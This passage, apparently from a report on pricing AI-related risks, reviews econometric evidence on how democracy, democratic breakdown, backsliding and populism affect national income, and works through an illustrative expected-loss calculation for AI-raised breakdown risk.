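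The method also cannot detect whether democracy has a lasting effect on how much a country benefits from new technology. Pesaran and Smith point out that institutions may shape this response to technology, and that a change in it would alter growth permanently, whereas other changes shift only the level of income. Their equation holds each country's response fixed for the whole period. If South Korea became better at absorbing technology because it democratized, the gain would be included in South Korea's fixed response and not in the estimated effect of democracy. The separate country trends that Acemoglu and colleagues tried had the same limitation and produced a similar figure of 6.1 percent.

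### One common factor or none

In *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020, updated May 2026), Czarnowske and Stammann allow for unequal responses in a different way. They keep the constants for countries and years, then search the unexplained part of income for a pattern over time that many countries share to different degrees, rather than using averages to represent worldwide forces. They also keep all 175 countries and correct for the bias from short records.

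Without any common factor, the corrected version of the original equation gave a long-run effect of 22.2 percent. With one common factor, the effect fell to 12.3 percent, with a standard error of 5.8, but remained statistically significant.

Both studies find a smaller long-run gain, but they disagree about the reason. In Czarnowske and Stammann's results, persistence hardly changed, from 0.967 to 0.958, while the yearly effect dropped from 0.73 to 0.52 percent. Pesaran and Smith found a higher yearly effect and far lower persistence. Their numbers imply that almost all of the gain arrives within a decade, while Czarnowske and Stammann's imply that it takes several decades.

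The number of common factors is also uncertain. Czarnowske and Stammann applied six statistical tests to the preferred equation, and three indicated one factor while three indicated none. In their simulations with highly persistent income, only two of the tests were reliable, and both had indicated none for the preferred equation. They treat that result with caution because it depends on a technical choice within the tests, and they prefer one factor because including too many does less harm than including too few. By that reasoning, two or three factors should also be acceptable, and these give estimates of 17.0 and 18.5 percent. The widely quoted halving is therefore the largest reduction they report.

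### Five instruments from history

All the estimates so far follow countries that changed regime. In *The Curse of Democracy*, Narita and Sudo (2021) instead examined whether countries that were more democratic in 2000 grew faster or slower over the next two decades. They measured democracy with V-Dem's electoral index and expressed the results per standard deviation, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark. China and the United States are three standard deviations apart.

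Because democracies also tend to be richer and older, Narita and Sudo used five historical instruments that economists had already used to study institutions. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2025) revised the work with newer data. The table gives the change in yearly GDP growth over 2001–2019, in percentage points, for one standard deviation more democracy.

| Instrument | Reason to expect a link with democracy | 2021 version | 2025 version |
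|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates of European settlers | Europeans settled, and built freer institutions, where fewer of them died | −2.2 | −2.5 |
| Population density in the 1500s | Europeans settled in sparsely populated places | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| British legal origin | Common law may protect civil liberties better | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Share of people speaking English or another major Western European language | It reflects Western political influence | −1.2 | −1.0 |
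| Crops and minerals | Some crops suited slave plantations, others small farms | −2.4 | −2.2 |

Only the language estimates could easily be zero. The average country grew by about 3.8 percent a year, so losing 2 points would cut its growth by more than half. Over 19 years, a country growing at 3.8 percent ends up with an economy 50 percent larger than one that starts at the same size and grows at 1.6 percent. Taken literally, the 2025 figure also implies that the United States would have grown 6.6 points a year faster with China's political system. That would attribute nearly all of China's lead in growth to its politics, so the estimate probably includes the effects of something else as well.

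### Other routes from history to growth

An instrument must affect growth only through democracy, and settler mortality fails this condition in ways that bias the estimate in opposite directions. The diseases that killed settlers may still slow growth where they are common, which would make democracy look better for growth than it is. But high settler mortality also goes with present-day poverty, and poor countries can grow quickly by adopting existing technology. Pesaran and Smith's figures for 1990 to 2019 imply that a country ten times poorer than another grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster. Many former colonies also export minerals and oil, for which Chinese demand rose steeply after 2000. Faster growth from poverty and from these exports would make democracy look worse for growth than it is.

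Suppose higher settler mortality lowers democracy by 0.8 standard deviations and goes with growth that is 2 points higher. Dividing 2 by −0.8 gives an effect of −2.5 points per standard deviation of democracy, as in Narita's estimate. If 1 of the 2 points came from catch-up growth, the true effect would be half as large, at −1.25 points.

Legal origin can affect growth other than through democracy. Economists first studied it because common law seems to protect investors better, which could raise growth under any political system. That would bias the estimate in democracy's favour, so it cannot explain the negative result, but the weighting of countries might. Narita and Sudo weight countries by GDP, which gives the United States 31 percent of the total across their 164 countries and a larger share among former colonies. The comparison therefore depends heavily on one country that is rich,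 democratic, slow-growing and governed by common law. However, they report that the effect stays negative with equal weights, and without the United States and China.

Narita and Sudo concede that none of the instruments is ideal, but argue that their faults probably differ, so five similar estimates are more convincing than one. For instance, dense populations in the 1500s may raise growth today through larger markets, which biases the estimate downwards, while disease biases it upwards. The argument is reasonable, but settler mortality, population density and legal origin all reflect how Europeans colonized the world. If former colonies where few Europeans settled grew quickly after 2000 for some shared reason, all three instruments would produce the same error. Narita's statistical test cannot detect a shared error because it only checks whether the instruments agree with one another.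 Even so, it rejected the language instruments in one version.

The 2025 revision adds a more demanding check, using methods that allow some of the instruments to be invalid. These methods produced seven estimates for growth in 2001–2019. All were negative, ranging from −0.5 to −4.6 points with a median of −1.3, but only two were significant at the 5 percent level. Narita concludes that allowing for invalid instruments does not substantially change the results. The direction is indeed the same, but the estimates are much less precise.

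### A change after 2000

Narita and Sudo ran the same analysis on 1981–2000 and found no negative effect of democracy. They infer that democracy began to harm growth around the turn of the century. The historical variables cannot have changed, so something linking them to growth must have changed. That could be the effect of democracy, but it could also be, for example, faster catch-up growth in poor countries or the rise of China.

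Eberhardt's finding points the other way. In his tests, most of the evidence that democracy raises income comes from the years after 2000. Both results can be right because they rest on different comparisons. A country that democratized in 1991 may have grown faster in 2005 than it would have under its old regime, but still more slowly than China. Narita also tried to estimate the effect of becoming more democratic since 2000, which is closer to what is needed to assess democratic erosion, but he could not establish a causal effect in either direction.

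He attributes the slowdown to populism, protectionism and political polarization, which rose more in democracies, and to slower growth in investment and trade there. If this is right, democracies grew more slowly because of what happened as they deteriorated, and it would be odd to conclude that further deterioration helps. The evidence on these channels also changed between versions of the paper, from no clear effect on productivity or school enrolment in 2021 to a finding in 2025 that democracy slowed both. Enrolment is a poor measure of progress anyway, because it has little room to grow in a country where nearly every child already attends school.

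### Growth figures from autocracies

All these studies rely on GDP figures reported by governments, and a government without a free press to check its figures can exaggerate them. The economist Luis Martínez tested for this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) by comparing official figures with satellite measurements of night-time light. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian countries reported larger increases in GDP. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. At that rate, true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

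When dictatorships exaggerate their growth, studies of countries that change regime miss part of democracy's effect. Suppose a country grows by 3 percent a year as a democracy and by 2 percent after democracy breaks down. If the new regime reports 2.7 percent, official figures show a loss of 0.3 percentage points a year when the true loss is 1 point. Official figures also understate the gain when a dictatorship democratizes, so this bias probably makes the 20 percent estimate and the smaller ones that followed it somewhat low. Methods that allow each country its own response to worldwide trends can correct for a steady exaggeration, but not for one that starts or stops when the regime changes.

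When autocracies exaggerate their growth, comparisons between countries make democracy look harmful. An autocracy that truly grows by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent, or 1.4 points more. Dividing that gap by the three standard deviations in democracy between China and the United States gives about 0.5 points per standard deviation, roughly a fifth of Narita's estimate.

Narita addressed this by using Martínez's light data in place of GDP and found that one standard deviation more democracy reduced the growth of night-time light by 2.3 points a year between 2001 and 2013. The number resembles the GDP result, but light grew by 6.8 percent a year on average, much faster than GDP. Scaled down in proportion, 2.3 points of light growth correspond to about 1.3 points of GDP growth. Light is also a flawed measure because it increases rapidly when poor countries extend their electricity networks.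 In addition, the satellites of that period could not register further brightening in the centres of large cities, which would tend to understate growth in rich democracies.

### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines estimates from many studies to calculate an average effect and look for reasons why the estimates differ. *Democracy and Economic Growth* (Doucouliagos and Ulubaşoğlu, 2008) combined 483 estimates from 84 studies. It found no direct effect of democracy on growth, but positive indirect effects through education, lower inflation, political stability and economic freedom. *Does democracy cause growth?* (Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni, 2020) combined about 2,000 estimates from 188 studies and found a positive direct effect.

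Neither result gives an assessor a percentage of income to use. Studies measure democracy on different scales, so meta-analysts usually convert the estimates into correlations. These show how closely democracy and growth move together, but not how much income changes when democracy does.

Publication bias may also distort the estimates. If journals preferred significant results, a study with a standard error of 7 would need an estimate of about 14 percent to be published, and the published average would be too high. The preference does not seem to have been strong, because most of the estimates that Doucouliagos and Ulubaşoğlu collected were insignificant. Of the rest, 27 percent of the total were positive and significant, and 15 percent were negative and significant.

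More seriously, pooling cannot remove a mistake that most of the studies share. If most of them assume parallel trends, their average depends on that assumption too. Several analyses of the same data also do not independently confirm one another. Eberhardt, Czarnowske and Stammann, and Pesaran and Smith all reused the 1960–2010 dataset, so any error in how it classifies regimes affects all three analyses.

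A range of about 5 to 20 percent of income fits this evidence on the long-run effect of a regime change better than any single figure. The lower end is more plausible if new democracies were already on different growth paths, and the upper end if democracy caused the difference. The estimates based on colonial history deserve less weight here because they compare different countries and colonial history is linked to growth in too many ways other than through democracy.

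| Study | Method | Estimated effect of democracy | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Country and year constants, past income | Income 21 percent higher in the long run | Parallel trends, same effect everywhere |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Regional waves as instrument | 31.5 percent higher, very imprecise | Waves affect income only through democracy |
| Eberhardt | Separate effect for each country | 10 to 12 percent higher | Slumps before transitions do not distort the comparison |
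| Czarnowske and Stammann | One to three estimated common factors | 12 to 19 percent higher | The chosen number of factors is sufficient |
| Pesaran and Smith | Own response to worldwide trends | 4 to 6 percent higher, not significant | Democracy does not change that response |
| Narita and Sudo | Five historical instruments, 2001–2019 | Growth about 2 points a year lower per standard deviation | History affects growth only through democracy |
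| Narita | Same, allowing for invalid instruments | 0.5 to 4.6 points lower, mostly not significant | Enough of the instruments are valid |
| Doucouliagos and Ulubaşoğlu | 483 pooled estimates | No direct effect, positive indirect effects | The studies do not share a bias |
| Colagrossi and colleagues | About 2,000 pooled estimates | Positive direct effect | The studies do not share a bias |

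## What happened to output where democracy declined

The studies behind the range of 5 to 20 percent mostly assume that losing democracy lowers output by as much as gaining it raises output. In the 2019 equation by Acemoglu and colleagues, one variable switches from 0 to 1 when a country democratizes and back to 0 when its democracy fails, so the two effects must be equal and opposite. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) point out in *The Political U* that the equation imposes this symmetry. An assessor who uses the 20 percent gain as an estimate of the loss is therefore relying on an assumption that the equation does not test.

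Losing democracy may not lower output at the same pace that gaining it raises output. Much of the gain from democracy seems to come through schooling and health, and people who went to school under an elected government keep their education after a coup, so that loss would appear only as worse-schooled generations replaced them. Investors, however, might leave within months of a government taking over the courts, even if they took years to trust those courts.

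Another reason, according to Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, is that countries that democratize become more alike, whereas countries that lose democracy can end up under a junta, a ruling party or an elected strongman. Democracies share competitive elections and some separation of powers. Those three kinds of regime all count as autocracies, but we shouldn't expect them to do the same economic damage.

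Researchers disagree about whether gaining or losing democracy has the larger effect on income. Campos and colleagues reanalyzed the 2019 data, estimating the effect separately for each group of countries that changed regime at the same time. Only losses of democracy had a statistically significant effect. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, using another method, found average gains of 3 to 4 percent after democratization and average losses of 1 to 2 percent after breakdown. They think timing explains some of the gap. They could follow new democracies for 23 years on average, but new autocracies for 11 or 12. Many of the breakdowns also came after the 2008 financial crisis, when the established democracies in the comparison group were growing slowly too.

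### Comparing breakdowns with lasting democracies

Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt studied 1999 to 2023, a period in which democracies collapsed 54 times. By V-Dem's Regimes of the World rule, 39 countries lost democracy at least once and 64 stayed democratic throughout. The researchers set aside countries that were always autocratic or only democratized. They then built a counterfactual for each of the 39 in three steps:

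1. From the incomes of the 64 lasting democracies, they extracted a few patterns over time that many of these countries share. These are common factors, and the method doesn't need to know what each one is.
2. For each of the 39 countries, they ran a separate regression that explains its income by these patterns and by a variable that marks the years of autocracy. Each country can respond to each pattern strongly, weakly or not at all.
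3. They averaged the 39 estimated effects of autocracy, giving less weight to extreme ones.

Suppose the only pattern countries share is steady growth of 2 percent a year, and one country responds to it at half strength, so that it would have grown by 1 percent a year. After its democracy breaks down, it grows by 0.8 percent instead. Ten years later its income is about 2 percent below what it would have been, but the average shortfall over those years is 1.1 percent. The regression estimates that average, so it understates a loss that is still growing.

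The method requires that the patterns found in lasting democracies matter equally, on average, in the countries that broke down. It does not require parallel trends. The classifications in the table below passed the researchers' test of this requirement, but several stricter thresholds for democracy failed.

The table gives the estimated percentage change in income per head under three definitions of breakdown. An asterisk marks results significant at the 10 percent level. "Episodes" refers to another V-Dem classification of regime changes, and the last column counts a breakdown when a country's electoral index falls below the worldwide average for 1961–2023.

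| Shared patterns included | Regimes of the World | Episodes | Electoral index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.89* | −1.93* | −0.12 |
| 2 | −1.44* | −2.05* | −1.48* |
| 3 | −1.04 | −1.47* | −1.60* |
| 4 | −1.58* | −1.80* | −1.52* |
| 5 | −0.65 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| 6 | −0.06 | +0.12 | −0.70 |

The headline loss of about 1.5 percent comes from the models with up to four patterns. With five or six, the estimated loss shrinks towards zero and is no longer statistically significant. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt consider those models too ambitious for such short records. Their concern is reasonable, because each country supplies at most 25 yearly observations and a model with six patterns has to estimate eight numbers from them. It could therefore wrongly attribute a real loss to the patterns.

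However, in their later study of US states, the same two researchers and their co-authors use four or five patterns and say that including more than needed does not bias the result. That claim rests on theory about large datasets, so it may not hold for 25 years of data. If it does hold, the extra patterns should mainly make the estimate noisier, and a fall to zero is harder to dismiss. The average loss could be 1.5 percent or zero.

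### The loss after two decades

Countries that spent longer as autocracies lost more output. Under the Regimes of the World rule, the loss is undetectable in the first years, about 2 percent after 16 years and 4 to 6 percent after two decades. An assessor looking for a long-run figure would probably choose the two-decade estimate, but it is less reliable than it looks.

The researchers drew that path by fitting a curve through one point per country, which shows the country's average effect at the number of years it spent as an autocracy. No single country followed the whole path. Only seven countries spent 19 to 22 years as autocracies: Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Fiji, Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar and Montenegro. They may have lost more because autocracy lasted longer, or because they had other troubles, including coups and a civil war. The researchers did find that violent conflict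 made little difference to their main results.

The count of years may also mix gains from democratization with losses from democratic breakdown. In the study's list of countries, Tunisia has 15 years of autocracy, 10 of democracy and one breakdown. Most of those 15 years came before its 2011 revolution. If the regression counts them all as autocracy, Tunisia's estimate largely measures what it gained by becoming a democracy.

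### Elections, courts and the press

To find out which institutions matter, Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt repeated the analysis for six parts of democracy: clean elections, freedom of expression, freedom of association, the rule of law, and the ability of courts and of legislatures to restrain the government. They tested each part with five thresholds and six different numbers of patterns, for a total of 180 models.

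Only the collapse of free and fair elections consistently lowered income, by 1 to 2.5 percent on average. The loss was about 2 percent 6 to 15 years after the collapse and about 4 percent after that. For the press, the courts and the other institutions, the estimates were close to zero and mostly insignificant. The researchers favour accountability as the explanation, since a government that voters can't remove has less reason to pay for things that benefit most people. Spending on education and social protection did fall after elections collapsed. The researchers found no fall in patents, research spending or productivity, though many of the models in this part of the study failed the comparison-group test.

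Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as fabricated recordings, affect the information people receive. If the finding is right, these harms reduce output only when they go on to damage elections, and an assessor using GDP would value most of them at or near zero.

V-Dem's ratings of free expression mainly cover pressures such as censorship and harassment of journalists, so they would largely miss an information supply that is free but full of fabrications. Its ratings of clean elections cover matters such as fraud, intimidation and the independence of the election authority. If AI misled voters in a properly run election, the score might not change at all. The best-supported estimate therefore applies to rigged elections and is of little use for elections in which voters were misled.

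Separate regressions also can't show how damage to one institution leads to damage to another. Suppose a government silences the press, and five years later rigs an election that no newspaper dares to question. The regressions would probably link the fall in income to elections, although the attack on the press made the fraud possible. An assessor would be wrong to conclude from this that press freedom has no economic value.

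### Backsliding in American states

*The economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues, 2025) examines gradual erosion inside a rich democracy rather than outright breakdown. It uses an index by the political scientist Jacob Grumbach that scores the 50 US states from 2000 to 2023 on 51 indicators, including waiting times at polling stations, voter registration rules, voting bans for people with criminal convictions, and gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party).

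The researchers rescaled the index to run from 0 to 1 and looked for episodes of sustained decline. An episode begins with a fall of at least 0.025 in one year. It counts if the total fall reaches 0.1 under their broad definition, 0.15 under the intermediate one or 0.2 under the narrow one. Under these definitions, 33, 22 and 18 states respectively had episodes, and the median state spent seven years in them. The researchers then applied the same method as in the breakdown study, taking the shared patterns from states that had no episodes.

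| Outcome | Estimated effect of backsliding | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 1 to 1.5 percent lower after seven years or more (narrow definition) | Insignificant once the model allows for a rebound afterwards |
| Income share of the top 10 percent | About half a percentage point higher at seven years | No effect in states with longer episodes |
| People in poverty | 3 to 5 percent more (narrow definition) | Weaker under the broader definitions |
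| Business research and development | 8 to 14 percent lower at seven years | 20 to 30 percent lower when the model treats the pandemic years separately |
| Patents granted | 3 to 4 percent lower | 14 to 18 percent lower when the model treats 2020 separately |
| Exports | No reliable effect | Little change |

The estimated income loss became statistically insignificant when the model included separate terms for the first four years after each episode. The method compares a state's income during an episode with its income in all other years, before and after. If income rises above its usual path once the episode ends, the episode looks worse by comparison, even if the state lost nothing at the time. Incomes were unusually high in the first three years after the episodes. The poverty, research and patent results survived this check.

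A measure based on GDP per head would have shown little or no harm in the backsliding states, even though more people became poor and companies did less research. The drop in research could still reduce output later, since new products take years to reach the market and the data end in 2023. The drop may also overstate the national loss, because a company that moves a laboratory from a backsliding state to another state reduces research in the first without changing the national total.

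The size of the research and patent effects is hard to trust. The patent estimate more than tripled when the researchers treated 2020 separately. An estimate this unstable can support the claim that innovation fell, but it is a poor basis for a dollar amount. Under the narrow definition, the patent models also failed the test of whether the comparison states were suitable.

Other policies may explain part of the result. Backsliding episodes were 17 to 20 percentage points more likely when Republicans controlled both chambers of a state's legislature than when the parties shared control. Republican-controlled states may also have chosen different taxes and welfare rules, which affect poverty directly. Boese-Schlosser and colleagues say the party in power is not the main driver of the economic patterns, but their main models don't separate the effect of backsliding from the effects of other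 changes that came with it.

Federal institutions probably limited the damage. A company in a backsliding state still has federal courts, the dollar and access to the whole American market. The researchers suggest this is why exports held up, since their related work on whole countries found that backsliding cut exports by around 11 percent, mostly through lower sales to democracies. Democratic erosion at the national level would weaken the institutions that probably protected these states.

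### Between democracy and autocracy

A democracy that declines usually becomes a hybrid regime first. Campos and colleagues classified about 170 countries as democracies, autocracies or hybrid regimes for each year from 1960 to 2024. A country counts as a democracy only if it scores above 0.368 on V-Dem's electoral index and above 5 on Polity's scale from −10 to 10, and Freedom House rates it "Free". Autocracies score near the bottom, and hybrids are the rest. Of the 177 moves away from democracy in the data, none went directly from democracy to autocracy. Hybrid regimes last almost 15 years on average, compared with 17 for autocracies and 23 for democracies, so many of them are more than a transitional stage.

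The researchers put these categories into the 2019 equation. Compared with hybrid regimes, long-run income was 24.1 log points higher in democracies (standard error 10.2) and 18.1 log points higher in autocracies (standard error 9.4). A democracy that became a permanent hybrid would thus end up about 21 percent poorer than if it had stayed democratic. Barro suspected the opposite pattern in 1994, when countries in the middle of the scale seemed to grow fastest.

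Campos and colleagues draw on an older theory to explain it. A secure dictator takes a share of everything the country produces, and so has some reason to want it to produce more. In a democracy, voters limit how much politicians can take. In a hybrid regime, several factions compete to take what they can without knowing how long they will stay in power, so none of them gains much by taking less. Investors also can't rely on the written rules, because officials often ignore them.

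The evidence that hybrids do worse than democracies is stronger than the evidence that they do worse than autocracies. When the researchers estimated the same equation from year-to-year changes, democracies' advantage over hybrids was 18.7 log points, but autocracies' advantage fell to 8.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Autocracies also tend to exaggerate their growth, which would overstate their lead over hybrids. However, income also fell when autocracies became hybrids in estimates that make fewer assumptions about how income evolves.

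Like the original estimate for democracy, the 20 percent figure depends heavily on persistence, which is 0.973 in these results. With the 2019 study's persistence of 0.963, the same yearly effect would give 17.8 log points for democracies instead of 24.1. The equation also assumes parallel trends, and relaxing that assumption cut the original 20 percent estimate considerably. This probably explains much of the gap between the 21 percent loss here and the 1.5 percent loss in the breakdown study, along with the fact that the first is a long-run effect and the second an average over about a dozen years.

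If the pattern is real, output falls when a democracy becomes a hybrid regime, then recovers if the government goes on to abolish meaningful elections. A measure of harm based on GDP would therefore count the last stage of democratic collapse as an improvement.

### Populists in office

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) studied populist leaders, most of whom came to power without ending democracy, in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*. They define a populist as a politician who divides society into "the people" and a corrupt elite, and claims to be the only true representative of the people. This definition does not depend on economic policy, so it covers left-wing populists who spend heavily as well as right-wing ones who are friendly to business. They used 770 books, chapters and articles to classify almost 1,500 leaders of 60 countries since 1900, and identified 51 clear cases of populism.

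"Populist Leaders and the Economy" mainly uses a method called synthetic control, which compares each country with a weighted mix of other countries, say 40 percent of one, 35 percent of another and 25 percent of a third. It sets the weights so that the mix's income followed the same path as the real country's before the populist took office. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. After 15 years, income per head was 10 percent lower than in the mix.

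The researchers also used panel regressions and estimated that growth was 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year lower. Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024) reproduced those results in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*. If growth stayed that much lower for 15 years, income would end up 11 to 14 percent lower, roughly in line with the other method.

Populists often take office after an economic crisis, which could bias the comparison. To address this, Funke and colleagues also matched countries on their history of crises and the quality of their institutions. They also ran placebo tests, pretending that populists had taken office in other countries or years, and the results supported their interpretation.

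The cause of the loss is harder to identify. Under populists, courts and the press lost independence, but tariffs, debt and inflation also tended to rise. Left-wing populists account for most of the fall in income. When a government weakens the courts and raises tariffs at the same time, the estimate cannot separate the effects of the two policies. An AI system that helped a government hold on to power would not necessarily lead it to raise tariffs.

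The 10 percent is an average over 51 cases that vary widely. Boese-Schlosser and colleagues mention a 2019 study that applied synthetic control to Donald Trump's first administration and found no effect on the US economy. That study was early and covered one term. Populists stay in office for eight years on average, twice as long as other leaders, so we may learn little about the usual damage from a single term.

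### The spread around the average

Economic outcomes vary much more under autocracy than under democracy, which average losses don't show. In the 1990s and 2000s, income per head fell over a decade in 28 percent of cases where the country began the decade as an autocracy, and in 7 percent of cases where it began as a democracy. Growth above 10 percent a year was also more common in autocracies, occurring in 5.5 percent of cases against 0.6 percent for democracies. The standard deviation of growth was about 4.8 percentage points for autocracies and 2.3 for democracies.

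Longer records, going back to the nineteenth century, show a similar pattern for crises. Income per head fell in about 29 percent of all years, and by more than 5 percent in about 9 percent of them. A country with Uruguay's 2019 electoral score (0.86) is about 8.5 percentage points less likely to have a year of falling income than one with Venezuela's (0.23), and 4.8 points less likely to have a fall of more than 5 percent. Part of this gap reflects lasting differences between countries. When researchers follow the same country as it becomes more or less democratic, the link between democracy and stable growth is only about a third as strong.

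One likely reason is that a single person's judgment counts for more in an autocracy. Economists have compared growth before and after leaders died of natural causes in office, and found that it changed noticeably when the leader was an autocrat but not when the leader was democratically elected. The kind of autocracy may matter more than autocracy itself. Boese-Schlosser and colleagues cite recent work by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu that finds the economic penalty concentrated in regimes where one person or a small group has captured power.

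Growth is about equally unstable in all countries that score below 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral index, and becomes much steadier as scores rise above that. A democracy that slid from 0.85 to 0.6 would therefore lose some of its protection against crises, even though it would still be a democracy.

Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt found no increase in volatility after elections collapsed. But that test covered at most 35 countries, and economic disasters are rare enough that 25 years may contain few of them. Their averaging method also gives extreme countries less weight. This protects the average from a single freak result, but it plays down the cases a risk assessor worries about, where a country's economy collapsed along with its democracy. Their 169 countries do not include Venezuela, perhaps the best-known recent example.

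Suppose that nine in ten democratic breakdowns cost nothing and the tenth costs 15 percent of income. The average loss is 1.5 percent, the same as if every country lost 1.5 percent. A government choosing how much to spend on prevention should treat the two cases differently, because a 15 percent fall is a depression, with mass unemployment and bankruptcies, while a 1.5 percent loss spread over a decade is barely noticeable.

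### Rich democracies

The richest of the 39 countries in the breakdown study was Hungary, with an average income of about $12,200 a head in 2015 prices. The median was Ukraine, with about $2,200. The United States, with $55,100, is in the comparison group. For countries that rich, the breakdown estimates are an extrapolation, as are the 2019 estimates.

The comparison group is a further problem for measuring erosion because it includes every country that stayed above the threshold, however much its institutions weakened. Brazil, Poland and the United States are all in it, and each has had a leader since 2010 whom political scientists describe as populist. If erosion short of breakdown also reduces income, some countries in the comparison group have lost income too, and the study underestimates the cost of decline.

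Hungary is the closest thing to a test, but the evidence there is mixed. In *The Democracy-Prosperity Link*, Madland, a fellow at the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, reports that Hungary fell from fourth to seventh in income per head among the 11 formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe that joined the EU. This was between 2010, when Viktor Orbán returned to power, and 2023. Growth and employment looked fine early in that period. But a country can drop in such a ranking because its neighbours did unusually well, and Hungary's income per head nearly doubled over the 25 years covered by the breakdown study.

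Madland argues that the research applies to the United States. He sees Trump as closer to the personal rulers who do the most economic damage than to the leaders of well-organized autocracies such as Singapore, and points to corruption, less reliable official statistics, rising debt, cuts to education and falling trade as early signs. Some of these would be economic mistakes under any government. For example, Madland cites an estimate that tariffs would reduce US output by 0.5 percent in 2025. That loss counts as harm from democratic erosion only if a president who respected the limits on the office would not have imposed the tariffs, or if Congress would have stopped them.

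A rich democracy might lose less than a poor one, because it has experienced officials, deep financial markets and many organizations that can resist the government. It might also lose more, because poorer countries can grow for years by adopting technology from abroad, while the richest depend on research, where the American states showed the largest declines. The existing studies cannot settle this. A loss of 1.5 percent that built up over ten years would lower growth by 0.15 percentage points a year, and growth in the United States often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

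## A worked estimate, and whether it holds in an AI economy

A loss too small to notice in a country's growth figures can still add up to a great deal of money. To price AI's contribution, an assessor has to combine the size of the loss, its timing, and the chance that AI causes it. The calculation below does this for an invented country with illustrative inputs, so the result is not an estimate of the actual harm.

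### The expected loss

The expected loss is the added probability of democratic breakdown due to AI, multiplied by the sum of the yearly losses that would follow, each converted to its value today:

Expected loss = *Δp* × Σ [ *ℓ*(t) × *Y*(t) / (1 + *r*)^t ]

- *Δp* is the added probability, meaning how much likelier breakdown is with AI than without it.
- *ℓ*(t) is the share of output that the country loses *t* years after the breakdown.
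- *Y*(t) is what the country would have produced that year as a democracy.
- *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future dollar loses value compared with a dollar today.
- Σ means adding up all the years in which the loss lasts.

Suppose the country produces $1 trillion a year and would stay that size. AI raises the chance of breakdown by 2 percentage points, say from 10 to 12 percent. A breakdown would lower output by 0.25 percent in the first year, 0.5 percent in the second, and so on up to 5 percent in the twentieth. The discount rate is 3 percent.

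| Year after breakdown | Share of output lost | Loss that year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 percent | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 5 | 1.25 percent | $12.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 10 | 2.5 percent | $25 billion | $18.6 billion |
| 20 | 5 percent | $50 billion | $27.7 billion |

The last column adds up to $354 billion over all twenty years, which is the loss if a breakdown occurs. Multiplying it by 0.02 gives an expected loss of $7.1 billion, or 0.7 percent of one year's output.

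This estimate counts losses for only twenty years, which assumes that output then returns immediately to its old path. If output instead stays 5 percent lower permanently, the country loses $50 billion a year from year 21 onwards. Those later losses are worth 50 / 0.03, or $1,667 billion, at the end of year 20, and 1,667 / 1.03^20, or $923 billion, today. Including them raises the loss given breakdown to $1,277 billion and the expected loss to $25.5 billion.

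### Changing the inputs

The studies of democracy and income support several very different values for the yearly loss. The table varies this value, keeps the other inputs fixed, and gives results in billions of dollars. A minus sign means that breakdown raises output.

| Effect of breakdown on output | Loss given breakdown, 20 years | Expected loss, 20 years | Loss given breakdown, for ever | Expected loss, for ever |
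|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rising to 5 percent | 354 | 7.1 | 1,277 | 25.5 |
| Loss of 1.5 percent from the first year | 223 | 4.5 | 500 | 10.0 |
| Loss rising to 20 percent | 1,417 | 28.3 | 5,108 | 102.2 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain rising to 5 percent | −354 | −7.1 | −1,277 | −25.5 |

The flat 1.5 percent loss comes from the study of countries where democracy broke down. Over twenty years it costs almost two thirds as much as the loss that climbs to 5 percent, because it starts immediately, when discounting has little effect. The 20 percent case assumes that losing democracy lowers output by as much as gaining it raises output. Some of the breakdown models found no effect, and the comparisons based on colonial history imply a gain that, taken literally, is far larger than the one in the table. If a country that became less democratic by one standard deviation grew 2 percentage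 points a year faster for twenty years, its extra output would have a present value of about $3.2 trillion.

The table also assumes that the economy never grows. If it would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, a loss rising to 5 percent would cost $460 billion over twenty years, or $4.7 trillion if the loss were permanent. The expected losses would be $9.2 billion and $93 billion.

The added probability of breakdown can change the size of the estimate most, though only the effect on output can turn the expected loss into an expected gain. An earlier hypothetical covert campaign raised an aspiring autocrat's chance of victory by 2 points. If one in five such winners went on to end democracy, the added probability would be 0.4 points and the expected loss over twenty years $1.4 billion. Using the experts' 18 percent for catastrophic power centralization instead would give $64 billion,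 45 times as much, although the 18 percent doesn't measure the chance of breakdown. The choice between a flat 1.5 percent loss and one rising to 20 percent changes the estimate about sixfold over twenty years. No study yet narrows the range for the added probability.

These differences would change decisions about safeguards. If the loss rises to 5 percent and ends after twenty years, a safeguard that costs $2 billion and removes a quarter of the added risk would prevent $1.8 billion of expected loss, so it wouldn't be worth buying. If the loss never ends, the same safeguard would prevent $6.4 billion.

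### Why governments have needed their citizens

The loss figures come from economies that ran on human work. Much of democracy's measured gain in output seems to come through schooling, health and tax revenue, and less certainly through investment and social peace. Acemoglu and colleagues found a larger gain where more people had secondary schooling. They suspect this is because educated populations have less at stake in conflicts over who gets what, which makes democracy more stable. If automation made education less valuable, this advantage could weaken.

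*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments invest in their people because citizens can vote them out, and also because governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The paper suggests that this need may matter even more than the vote. This need also restrains dictators, who depend on police officers and soldiers who can refuse orders. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments had economic reasons to educate their people, and democracy followed about two generations later.

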